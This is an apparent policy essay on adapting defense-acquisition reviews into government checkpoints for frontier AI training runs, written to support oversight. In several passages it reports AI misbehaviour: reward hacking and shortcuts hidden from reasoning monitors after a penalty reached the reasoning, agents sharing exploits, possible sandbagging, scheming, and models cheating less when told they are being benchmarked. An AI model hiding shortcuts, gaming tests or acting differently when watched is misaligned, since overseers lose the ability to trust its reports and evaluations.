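Voluntary agreements also influence companies more than the word "voluntary" suggests. After the June executive order, Skadden's client note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's 30-day period. But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have already renegotiated their testing agreements with CAISI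 to match this administration's AI plan. The next administration may want different terms.

The first premise is partly true. A defense program office can use small sanctions often, such as withholding $500,000 until the contractor closes an action item. The government's main sanction against an AI developer is to block a release, which is far too drastic for a missing test report.

### Premise two: there is a specification to review against

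A reviewer can tell that the hypothetical cruise missile's engine has a problem because it was specified to burn 80 kilograms of fuel an hour and burned 88 in the test. Nobody writes a comparable specification for a general-purpose model. Its developer hopes it will be good at many things, and outsiders worry mostly about abilities and habits that nobody asked for. For example, without OpenAI asking for either, its models developed a fondness for goblins and its agents left each other notes that they later used to share exploits.

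Officials can specify what a model must *not* be able to do, as the NSA's classified hacking benchmark does in effect, but it is harder to show that a system lacks an ability than to show that it has one. A single flight of 1,000 kilometers shows that a missile can go that far. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. Testers who try 300 tasks have a 97 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if customers run a million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 percent, and even that assumes the trials resemble real use.

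The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns government testers that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Small changes in the input can alter a model's output, and the output depends in complicated ways on the training data, so testers cannot safely generalize from the cases they tried. The guidebook recommends checking early that each requirement is testable and working out how troops will use the system. This is good advice for a model with one job, such as identifying ships by sonar, but it is harder to apply to a frontier model, which has no settled list of uses.

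Even a model with one job may lack an agreed pass mark. Pentagon testers are moving toward the *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of situations. Courtney, a Navy officer, points out that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's case.

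A better reply is that weapons reviews look beyond the specification. Engineers at a preliminary design review also examine hazard analyses, which cover ways a weapon could hurt people even if it meets every requirement. Reviewers of an AI model could likewise examine hazards such as hacking or biological weapons. Hazard analysis works well on a fuel tank because engineers know most of the ways that tanks fail, but nobody has such a complete list for AI models. So this premise also holds in part. Reviewers can check a model for dangers that someone has identified and built a test for, but they will probably miss many of the others.

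### Premise three: reviewers can judge the design before anyone builds it

An engineer can tell from the drawing of a fuel tank how much fuel it will hold. A training plan sets out the model's architecture, its data and the amount of computing, but an expert who reads all of it cannot work out whether the model will be able to break into a bank's computers. The weights determine that, and they do not exist until training produces them. Even then, an expert cannot read them like a drawing, because individual weights generally have no straightforward meaning.

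DoD no longer judges much of its software from plans. Its *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), also known as Instruction 5000.87, replaces Milestones A, B and C with a planning phase and an execution phase. During planning, users describe what they need, and the program office works out how to buy and test it. An official then approves the start of execution based on a statement of needs, an agreement on users' involvement, an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate.

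From then on, people mostly judge working software. The program must put a first usable release into operation within a year of committing money to development, and deliver new capabilities at least once a year after that. Users assess at least once a year whether the improvements were worth the cost. Programs automate as much testing as they can and give government testers the results. *Leveraging Modern Systems Engineering Principles* (Hettema and Alexander, 2026), a paper from DoD's systems engineering office, suggests that at least 80 percent of a program's reviews should use shared digital models instead of packages of documents.

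Senior officials see less of programs on the software pathway, which are exempt from the rules for major programs, whatever they cost. These programs send data to the under secretary for acquisition twice a year, but the under secretary's office may use the data only to judge how well the pathway works, not to oversee individual programs. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) points out that teams still have to do a lot of design work at the start, because software must be safe, secure and easy to upgrade before troops can use it. IDA estimates that a first release built in under a year will contain at most about 250,000 lines of code.

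AI training fits this pathway better than it fits the milestone sequence, because a developer can test a small model or a snapshot long before the final one is ready. The fit is still imperfect, because a software team chooses which features to add next and can read the code when one fails, whereas a training run may improve many abilities at once, including some that nobody chose.

Lugo and Davis looked at whether the pathway's rules give a program office enough guidance to buy AI. They invented a program called Targeting AI, which combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. For comparison, they invented a flight-planning program that does not learn from data. They then took both through the pathway's planning phase and asked whether the rules said clearly who must do what, and when:

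| Concern | Guidance for Targeting AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Much of the AI-specific advice is in supplements that a program office could overlook |
| Data and data rights | Partial | Standards for where training data came from and how well people labeled them |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, training settings and weights |
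| Updates and monitoring | Partial | Clear triggers for retraining |
| Human oversight | Partial | Review points and standard criteria |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner in areas involving testing, data and traceability, so those gaps come from the AI rather than from vague rules in general. But the study is limited because one analyst assigned all the grades, and Lugo and Davis judged the written rules, not how real programs turned out.

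The traceability gap matters most for anyone who wants to review training. Without a traceability record, a program office might not be able to tell whether a bad targeting recommendation came from poisoned data, a tampered model or an ordinary software flaw. As the customer, DoD could demand the record, but its rules do not clearly require program offices to do so.

DoD's AI testing guidebook offers a partial solution, which is to involve testers from the beginning, including during research that comes before a formal program. Developers keep refining a model, so testers who arrive at the end have missed many of the changes. But the guidebook leaves generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to future editions, and DAU listed no new edition as of April 2026. DoD therefore offers the least guidance on frontier developers' main methods.

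### What small runs and training loss can forecast

Developers have one forecast that resembles an engineering calculation. Suppose they train three small models with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, and the models finish with losses of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82. The loss fell by 0.10 and then by 0.08, so the second tenfold increase in computing brought four-fifths of the improvement from the first. If that ratio holds, the next two tenfold increases will lower the loss by 0.064 and 0.051, and a model trained with 10²⁶ operations will finish at about 0.70. A reviewer could record that forecast before the large run starts and later ask the developer to explain any difference from the actual loss.

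OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants to build shared safety standards on this measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models and urges other developers to adopt the metric (*perplexity* is another way of expressing loss). Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan describes the OpenAI proposal as a series of common limits. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. That is close to a milestone decision in defense acquisition, except that the company itself would make it.

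Extrapolating from a past trend can also produce badly wrong forecasts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) presents an analysis of OpenAI's data on 13 models by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the old trend by nine months would have predicted a drop of less than 0.02, while the new rate gives about 0.12.

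There may be an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all its accumulated improvements at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is partly an artifact of measurement. Either way, OpenAI's staff may have forecast each run accurately from small ones, but outsiders who see only past releases should not expect to forecast as accurately.

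A reviewer could have a correct forecast of a model's loss and still not know what the model will be able to do. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. A reviewer would want to know which capabilities those are. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

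Loss also doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

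A cap could also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Lorica reports that Anthropic has raised this concern. Scores would be hard to compare across companies because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens.

The third premise does not hold for AI training. Reviewers can check a training plan for missing safeguards and compare the forecast loss with the actual loss, but they can't learn most of what they want to know until there is a working model to test. They therefore need to know how early in training such tests become informative, and they can't determine that from loss alone.

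### Premise four: the work comes in steps that someone can stop

Officials have years to make decisions about a weapons program. The largest AI training runs take three to four months by most outside estimates, according to gw, and the hypothetical run with 50,000 chips takes 59 days. Defense procedures would be too slow for runs this short. The hypothetical engine report reaches the Air Force 75 days after the test ends, which is longer than that entire 59-day run. A contractor has 45 days to send its first plan for fixing a serious defect.

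The Pentagon is no faster at adopting AI. Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize new software for their networks, although the January memo calls for new models to be in use within 30 days. The memo sets up a board that can waive only requirements that are not set by law, and the board takes up obstacles one at a time.

In every other respect, training is easier to stop than a weapons program. Engineers can save a snapshot, halt the run and resume from it weeks later. When the Navy stopped work on four frigates, it had to plan on spending $2 billion to keep the shipyard and its workers busy. A developer can move its chips to another job the same day. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, 50,000 of them cost $2.4 million a day. A two-week pause would then waste about $34 million if the developer had nothing else to run, and much less if it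 did.

Reviewers could also test a copy of the model while training continues, which nobody can do with a half-built ship. But in a 59-day run, about another quarter of the training would take place during a two-week review, so reviewers would learn about the model but have little control over its training.

Stopping a training run achieves less than stopping a weapon program, however, because the saved model weights may already be dangerous, whereas a canceled missile program leaves drawings and parts. Someone could steal the weights, or the developer could use them internally, so a decision to stop has to cover what happens to them.

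The fourth premise holds because AI training has distinct steps, and pausing between them is cheap by defense standards. But the government has no review process that can finish in days.

### Premise five: the government can staff the work and keep the secrets

The government may struggle to staff reviews of AI training. SBIRS went wrong partly because the government had lost the engineers who could question a contractor, and DoD cut its civilian workforce by about 10 percent in 2025. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, stops at a little under $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Few people know both defense acquisition and AI. In Lugo and Davis's study, only one of the two authors had the defense acquisition experience to grade the guidance.

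DoD is also still working out how to assess the AI it buys. Courtney notes a 2023 GAO finding that the department had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI. In December 2025, Congress ordered DoD to set up a team by June 2026 to write a common framework for assessing models, including performance standards and testing procedures.

The best reply is that reviewers do not need to be able to build a frontier model. The analysts who found the A-12's billion-dollar overrun could not have designed a stealth bomber. CAISI's evaluations show that the government can already do some of this work. Testing a model for hacking ability takes security experts, and the NSA already employs them. Judging whether a reward in reinforcement learning will encourage deception takes much rarer knowledge, so the government would probably have to hire from AI companies or rely on outside specialists.

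The choice of agency matters as much as the number of staff. Hegseth wrote in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whatever the merits of that view for a military in a race, an agency that holds it will find it hard to recommend a delay. CAISI should find it easier, because it does not have to field the models it tests.

A developer has reason to hesitate before giving the government its weights, because a thief who copies them has the whole product, whereas someone who steals a missile's drawings still needs a factory. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The December 2025 law named model theft and tampering among the threats to military AI and gave DoD 180 days to write a department-wide policy on them, which suggests that the existing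 rules were not enough.

However, defense contractors have trusted the government with proprietary designs for decades, under licenses that restrict who may see them. Reviewers can also avoid holding the most valuable material. DCMA's staff work in the contractor's plant, and model reviewers could likewise examine weights and training records on the developer's computers. The developer would then control what the reviewers see, which is the usual drawback of inspecting material without receiving it.

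The A-12 also showed the harm of too much secrecy, so a review of AI training would need enough people with security clearances outside the immediate team to notice a mistake. The fifth premise partly holds. The government can staff and secure a small number of focused tests today, but it would need many more specialists to follow several companies' training runs at once.

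## Which defense mechanisms could become checkpoints in a training run

The government has few people who can review AI training, so a mid-run checkpoint is worth having only if it can catch a fault that a test of the finished model would miss. Google described such a fault in October 2026.

### A training fault that a final test could miss

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring software scans that reasoning for signs of trouble. One kind of trouble is *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task, such as editing a test so that a broken program passes. Google meant to discourage shortcuts with a penalty, but in one training run the software accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning.

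*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions.

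Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks at the start of training and 126 at the end. It would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and about 46 at the end, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed about four times as many at the end.

A tester with only the finished model could still find shortcuts by checking its solutions one by one. But a tester who relied on the model's reasoning might see few mentions of shortcuts and conclude that the model seldom takes them. A tester who could also compare snapshots from the start and end of the run would see mentions fall while shortcuts rose, and one who read the training settings could find the cause.

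Google found this fault itself, in a small run that was not part of any production model, so the case does not prove that outsiders would have caught it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses it to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. An inspector could check whether a developer follows such a rule by comparing the actual settings with the company's own procedure, much as DCMA checks a leak test.

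### What others have proposed

One detailed set of checkpoints comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The paper imagines that the US government has taken direct control of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. It takes no position on whether the government should do that. The project would stop at four points:

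- before pretraining
- after pretraining
- before the model's first internal use
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the technical team would have to justify continuing at each checkpoint with a *safety case*, an assurance case about safety. A board of technical experts would have to approve it by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse puts the burden of proof on the team because a model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and because leaders who fear a rival might accept inconclusive results. The paper concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A critic could fairly reply that requiring a safety case nobody can write amounts to a ban. The proposal also assumes that the government runs the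 project, so it does not explain how officials would get the same powers over a private company.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare legal arrangements for private companies. Their RAND report is about protecting models from theft and tampering, not about how models behave, but many of the legal choices are the same. They studied seven US regimes for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched four options for AI:

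| Option | Who has to comply | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that Congress makes mandatory | All high-risk developers | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to federal agencies | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

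Mitch and colleagues do not recommend a single regime, but they think government-led ones may be warranted if decision-makers believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and lighter ones if the risk is smaller.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, makes the most direct case for examining training itself in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Its main concern is *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model might show such goals partway through training and then learn to hide them. Apollo wants outsiders to test snapshots of the model, inspect training data and review the developer's decisions. It thinks developers' own safety teams are too rushed to look for a problem that does not hurt the product, and that there is little reason to believe a company's unsupported assurances. But Apollo admits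 that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so it is unclear how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo also plans to do these assessments itself, which gives it an interest in the outcome.

A limited trial began in November 2026. OpenAI agreed to let four organizations examine its work from inside, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception, according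 to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessors can examine OpenAI's work, but none of the published terms lets them stop a run.

Developers may eventually accept a legal duty. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The principles include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and resident evaluators with employee-like access, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

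### Eight defense mechanisms and their AI versions

These papers mostly base their proposals on practices in other fields, such as nuclear power, aviation and financial auditing. The table's comparison with defense acquisition is new, although several of the AI versions resemble those proposals.

| Defense mechanism | Version for AI training | Main cost | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit criteria | Tests and pass marks that the developer records before the run | Staff time, and criteria that go out of date | An agreement, or a law that requires registration |
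| Independent assessment | An outside team tests snapshots and writes its own report | Scarce specialists | An agreement; a law would make access a right |
| Signed decision with a duty to report changes | A named person approves each stage, and the developer reports changes that undermine the evidence | Small, unless the duty covers trivial changes | Company policy; a law if officials are to receive the reports |
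| Contract data list | A list of training records, each with a due date and a named reader | Preparing and protecting the records | A contract or a law |
| Access without delivery | Reviewers use the weights on the developer's computers | Secure rooms and computing time | An agreement or a law |
| Staff in the plant | Reviewers with desks at the developer | Salaries, and the risk that reviewers grow too friendly | An agreement or a law |
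| Corrective action requests | Graded notices with deadlines in days | Disputes over the grade | A law; without one, a notice is only a request |
| Milestone approval | Power to pause a run or refuse the next stage | Delay and idle chips after a false alarm | A law with time limits and a right of appeal |

If the criteria were fixed in advance, reviewers could tell whether a developer lowered its standards after seeing the results. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a team to report an ability at a level well below the one at which it must stop. For example, if the last model solved 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, the developer might have to report when the new model solves 20 percent and pause when it solves 50 percent. Reviewers would then have some time to react.

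An independent assessment could reveal dangers that the training team has overlooked or has a reason to play down, but it needs many people. Keeping a team of six, like Apollo's, at each of the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI would take 30 specialists all year, just to study one type of risk.

A signed decision records who accepted which risk and on what evidence. The duty to report changes matters more in AI than in weapons, because developers keep adjusting a training run. Apollo Research suggests that developers log what they saw at each decision and how they responded. Each fix may be reasonable, but a long series of fixes can select a model whose faults are hidden. If each fix has a 90 percent chance of removing a fault and a 10 percent chance of only hiding it, then after ten independent fixes there is a 65 percent chance that the model has at least one hidden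 fault.

A data list would name the records the developer must keep, such as the code that computes rewards, samples of what the model tried, the log of changes and the monitoring alerts. Reviewers could learn from it, before the run starts, that the developer does not plan to keep one of these. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo its records of training interventions, so at least one developer keeps some records of this kind. Reviewers would also need an index of records not on the list, similar to the data accession list in a defense contract.

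Access without delivery would let reviewers test the weights and read the records without taking copies away, but the developer could watch their work. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train the next model to answer them, making the test a poor measure of the model's real abilities. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise want remote evaluations to protect both sides. A fair arrangement would therefore need an area of the developer's computing system where the training team cannot see the reviewers' tests.

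Resident inspectors would learn things that nobody writes in a formal report, such as an engineer's worry about a grader. The OpenAI trial only partly allows this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". She said that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

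The government could use graded notices as a milder response than blocking a release. A missing log entry might get the lowest grade, with two days to correct it. If the monitoring system had been off for a week, the notice would go to the chief executive. The government could also count repeated notices to judge how well a developer corrects its own problems. Mitch and colleagues include corrective action plans and graduated penalties in their mandatory option.

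Developers have more reason to answer questions from someone who can halt a training run, though the power to halt provides no information by itself. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even a junior member of the technical staff halt a run at once, and would require more senior approval the longer the halt lasted. The proposal draws partly on Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production. A private developer could adopt this rule immediately, but giving government reviewers a similar power would require a law.

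### One training run through five checkpoints

The invented model from earlier needs 59 days of pretraining on 50,000 chips. If it then spends 11 days learning from good answers, 50 days in reinforcement learning, and 30 days in internal use and final testing, the whole schedule takes 150 days.

Suppose also that Congress has given CAISI access to training records and the power to hold a model back for up to 14 days, or longer with a court's approval. The numbers in the exit criteria are invented too, since nobody has agreed on real ones.

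| Checkpoint | Documents | Tests | Exit criteria | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the large run (day 0) | Training plan, forecast of the loss, security plan, data list | Reviewers' tests on the small trial models | Pass marks on record; staff have shown that they can halt a run | Developer's head of safety |
| 2. Midway through pretraining (day 30) | Loss records, log of changes | Hacking and biology tasks, after brief extra training of a snapshot | Loss within 0.02 of the forecast; no score at the pause level | Head of safety; training continues unless someone orders a pause |
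| 3. Before large-scale reinforcement learning (day 70) | Tasks, graders and reward code | Attempts to cheat the graders; a two-day trial run | No penalty or reward reaches the written reasoning; no known way to cheat in a sample of 300 tasks | Head of safety, with the outside assessor's written agreement |
| 4. Before internal use as an agent (day 120) | Log of changes, monitoring plan, list of permissions | Comparison of snapshots; planted misbehavior to test the monitors | Monitors catch 95 percent of planted cases; unmentioned shortcuts have not risen | CAISI official |
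| 5. Before release (day 150) | Record of incidents in internal use, list of changes since day 120 | Final version, with and without safeguards | No serious notice still open; the tested version is the one for release | CAISI official, who gives written reasons |

The first checkpoint resembles a preliminary design review, but reviewers mostly learn whether the developer is prepared, not what the model will be able to do.

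The date of the second checkpoint is partly arbitrary. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests after each doubling of *effective compute*, which counts efficiency improvements as well as raw operations. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If the developer's last model took 10²⁵ operations and efficiency has not changed, OpenAI's rule would require tests on about days 12, 23 and 46 of this run, Anthropic's on day 23 and Google DeepMind's on day 35. The checkpoint includes the brief extra training because tests of a raw snapshot can understate the danger.

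The third checkpoint most closely resembles a critical design review, because reviewers can read the reward code and try to cheat the graders before the model does. If they find no flaws in a random sample of 300 tasks, up to about 1 percent of all the tasks could still be flawed, as with the 300 trials in the earlier example. Reviewers know less about which rewards will encourage bad habits. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Reviewers could use such measurements one day, but they are too new to serve as a pass mark.

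The fourth checkpoint has to come before the model can act on real systems, even in a test. The Hugging Face incident began during an evaluation, so a rule that covered only everyday internal use would have applied too late.

Suppose this developer repeats Google's mistake, and its penalty also reaches the written reasoning. At the third checkpoint, a reviewer could find the faulty setting in the reward code, and an engineer could correct it that afternoon. If everyone missed it, the comparison of snapshots at the fourth checkpoint might show that, per 1,000 tasks, mentions of shortcuts had fallen from 40 to 15 while actual shortcuts had risen from 45 to 55, so unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 5 to 40. The developer would have to return to the day 70 snapshot and repeat 50 days of reinforcement learning, which would cost $120 million at the earlier figure of $2.4 million a day. If reviewers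 had tested snapshots every two weeks, they could have found the fault on day 84, when the loss was about $34 million.

### How much time the reviews would take

If each of the five reviews takes 30 days and the developer waits for each one, the schedule doubles from 150 days to 300. Three of the reviews interrupt training, so if the developer has no other use for the chips, they could sit idle for 90 days, at a cost of up to $216 million.

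Reviews that run alongside the work would take much less time:

| Checkpoint | When reviewers work | Wait if they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | While the developer trains small models | None |
| 2 | While pretraining continues | None |
| 3 | Mostly during pretraining, when engineers are writing the tasks and graders | 3 days |
| 4 | Mostly during reinforcement learning, on earlier snapshots | 3 days |
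| 5 | During the 30 days of internal use and final testing | None |

A run without findings would take 156 days. If each checkpoint had a one in five chance of a finding that stopped work for 14 days, the run would take 170 days on average. Even a finding at every checkpoint would bring the total only to 226 days, assuming the developer did not have to repeat any training.

Apollo Research also expects its assessments to run in parallel without delaying releases. It contrasts them with tests of the final model, which can't start until the model is nearly ready.

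When a review runs in parallel with training, training has moved on by the time reviewers report a problem. That is usually acceptable during pretraining, because the developer can delete the newer weights and return to an earlier snapshot. It is much less acceptable once the model can act on real systems, because restoring a snapshot cannot undo a break-in. The fourth and fifth checkpoints should therefore require approval before the developer proceeds, while the second can let training continue by default.

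### Where the scheme could fail

**Trade secrets.** Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that someone can pass on in a sentence. Training data are mostly the first kind, and a developer can protect them by limiting how much leaves its computers. The design of a new training method is the second kind, and once a reviewer knows it, the main protection is a promise of confidentiality. The rules for OpenAI's trial include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo also suggests starting with old training runs, whose secrets are worth less.

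Confidentiality can also weaken the findings. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. A government reviewer with a security clearance could see the full version, so this would be less of a problem for officials than for the public.

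**Box-ticking.** AI developers could submit safety cases as empty as some of the frigate's design documents. The best protection is for reviewers to run some tests themselves. It can also help to build safety cases around specific claims, which reviewers can try to refute more easily than a general description of a safety program. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) is built around such claims, including that its models have weak deception abilities on complex tasks, and it examines whether deception could distort the evidence. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that every developer should be able to support, including that training did not encourage the model to undermine its developers.

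**Models that behave differently when tested.** *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that tempted Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34 percent of trials, but in only 7 percent after the author added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. If a checkpoint allowed shortcuts in at most 10 percent of trials, Fable 5.2 would pass with that line and fail without it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of a model recognizing it is being tested rose from 1–2 percent in an older Claude model to 20.6 percent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

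Checkpoints during training help somewhat, because reviewers can examine what the model did in training and in real internal use instead of relying only on staged tests. They can also look for when the model first becomes aware that it is being tested. But a model may recognize training tasks as tests too, and a passing score at any of the five checkpoints would be weaker evidence for a model like Fable 5.2 than for an older one.

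**Improvements after the last checkpoint.** A developer could pass the fifth checkpoint and then give the model new tools or train it further. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an approach that would test a model again after major updates, new tools or outside advances that bring out new abilities. The defense equivalent is the delta-PDR. A higher score on the reviewers' tests should probably trigger the new review, since the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so before such a release reviewers should try training the model further to see what others could make of it.

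**Developers abroad.** American officials could require a foreign company to pass the fifth checkpoint before it sold a model in the United States, but they would have trouble checking its training records and could not stop its training. They could do even less about weights that anyone can download from a foreign website. Foreign rivals could gain a great deal if reviews in sequence delayed every American model by 150 days, but a delay of 6 to 20 days from reviews in parallel would make little difference, so foreign competition is mainly an argument against reviews in sequence. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the United States to develop technology, possibly built into the chips, for verifying an international agreement, but that would not help until other countries had signed one.

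### The case for testing only before release

The simplest alternative is to drop the first four checkpoints and improve the existing one. Testers would examine the version that customers and criminals will use, and they would need far less access to trade secrets. The government has experience with this kind of test, and developers have shown that they will accept it. OpenAI agreed to the voluntary federal review within days of the June order, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

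If staff are limited, ten good testers at the end might also learn more than two at each of five checkpoints. Early reviews could create false confidence, because a clean result from a day-30 snapshot is weak evidence about the finished model. Officials who had approved four earlier stages might also find it awkward to refuse the last one, much as a weapon program becomes harder to cancel as more money is spent on it.

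Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final model is not enough. Serious harm could occur during internal use, before release. Many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Apollo adds that a final test could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

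Which side is right depends on the danger. If the main worry is that a customer will use the model to attack a bank or make a weapon, a thorough test before release addresses most of the risk, and the earlier checkpoints add little except warning time. If the worry is that a model will cause harm inside the company, or that training has taught it not to mention its shortcuts, the final test comes too late or doesn't examine the right things. Both worries are serious enough to justify more than a final test, but not necessarily all five checkpoints. If the government could staff only one more, it should probably choose the one before the model is used internally as an agent, and request the reward code and snapshots from reinforcement learning at that point. Developers could handle the first two checkpoints mostly by themselves, as long as they kept the records that reviewers would need later.
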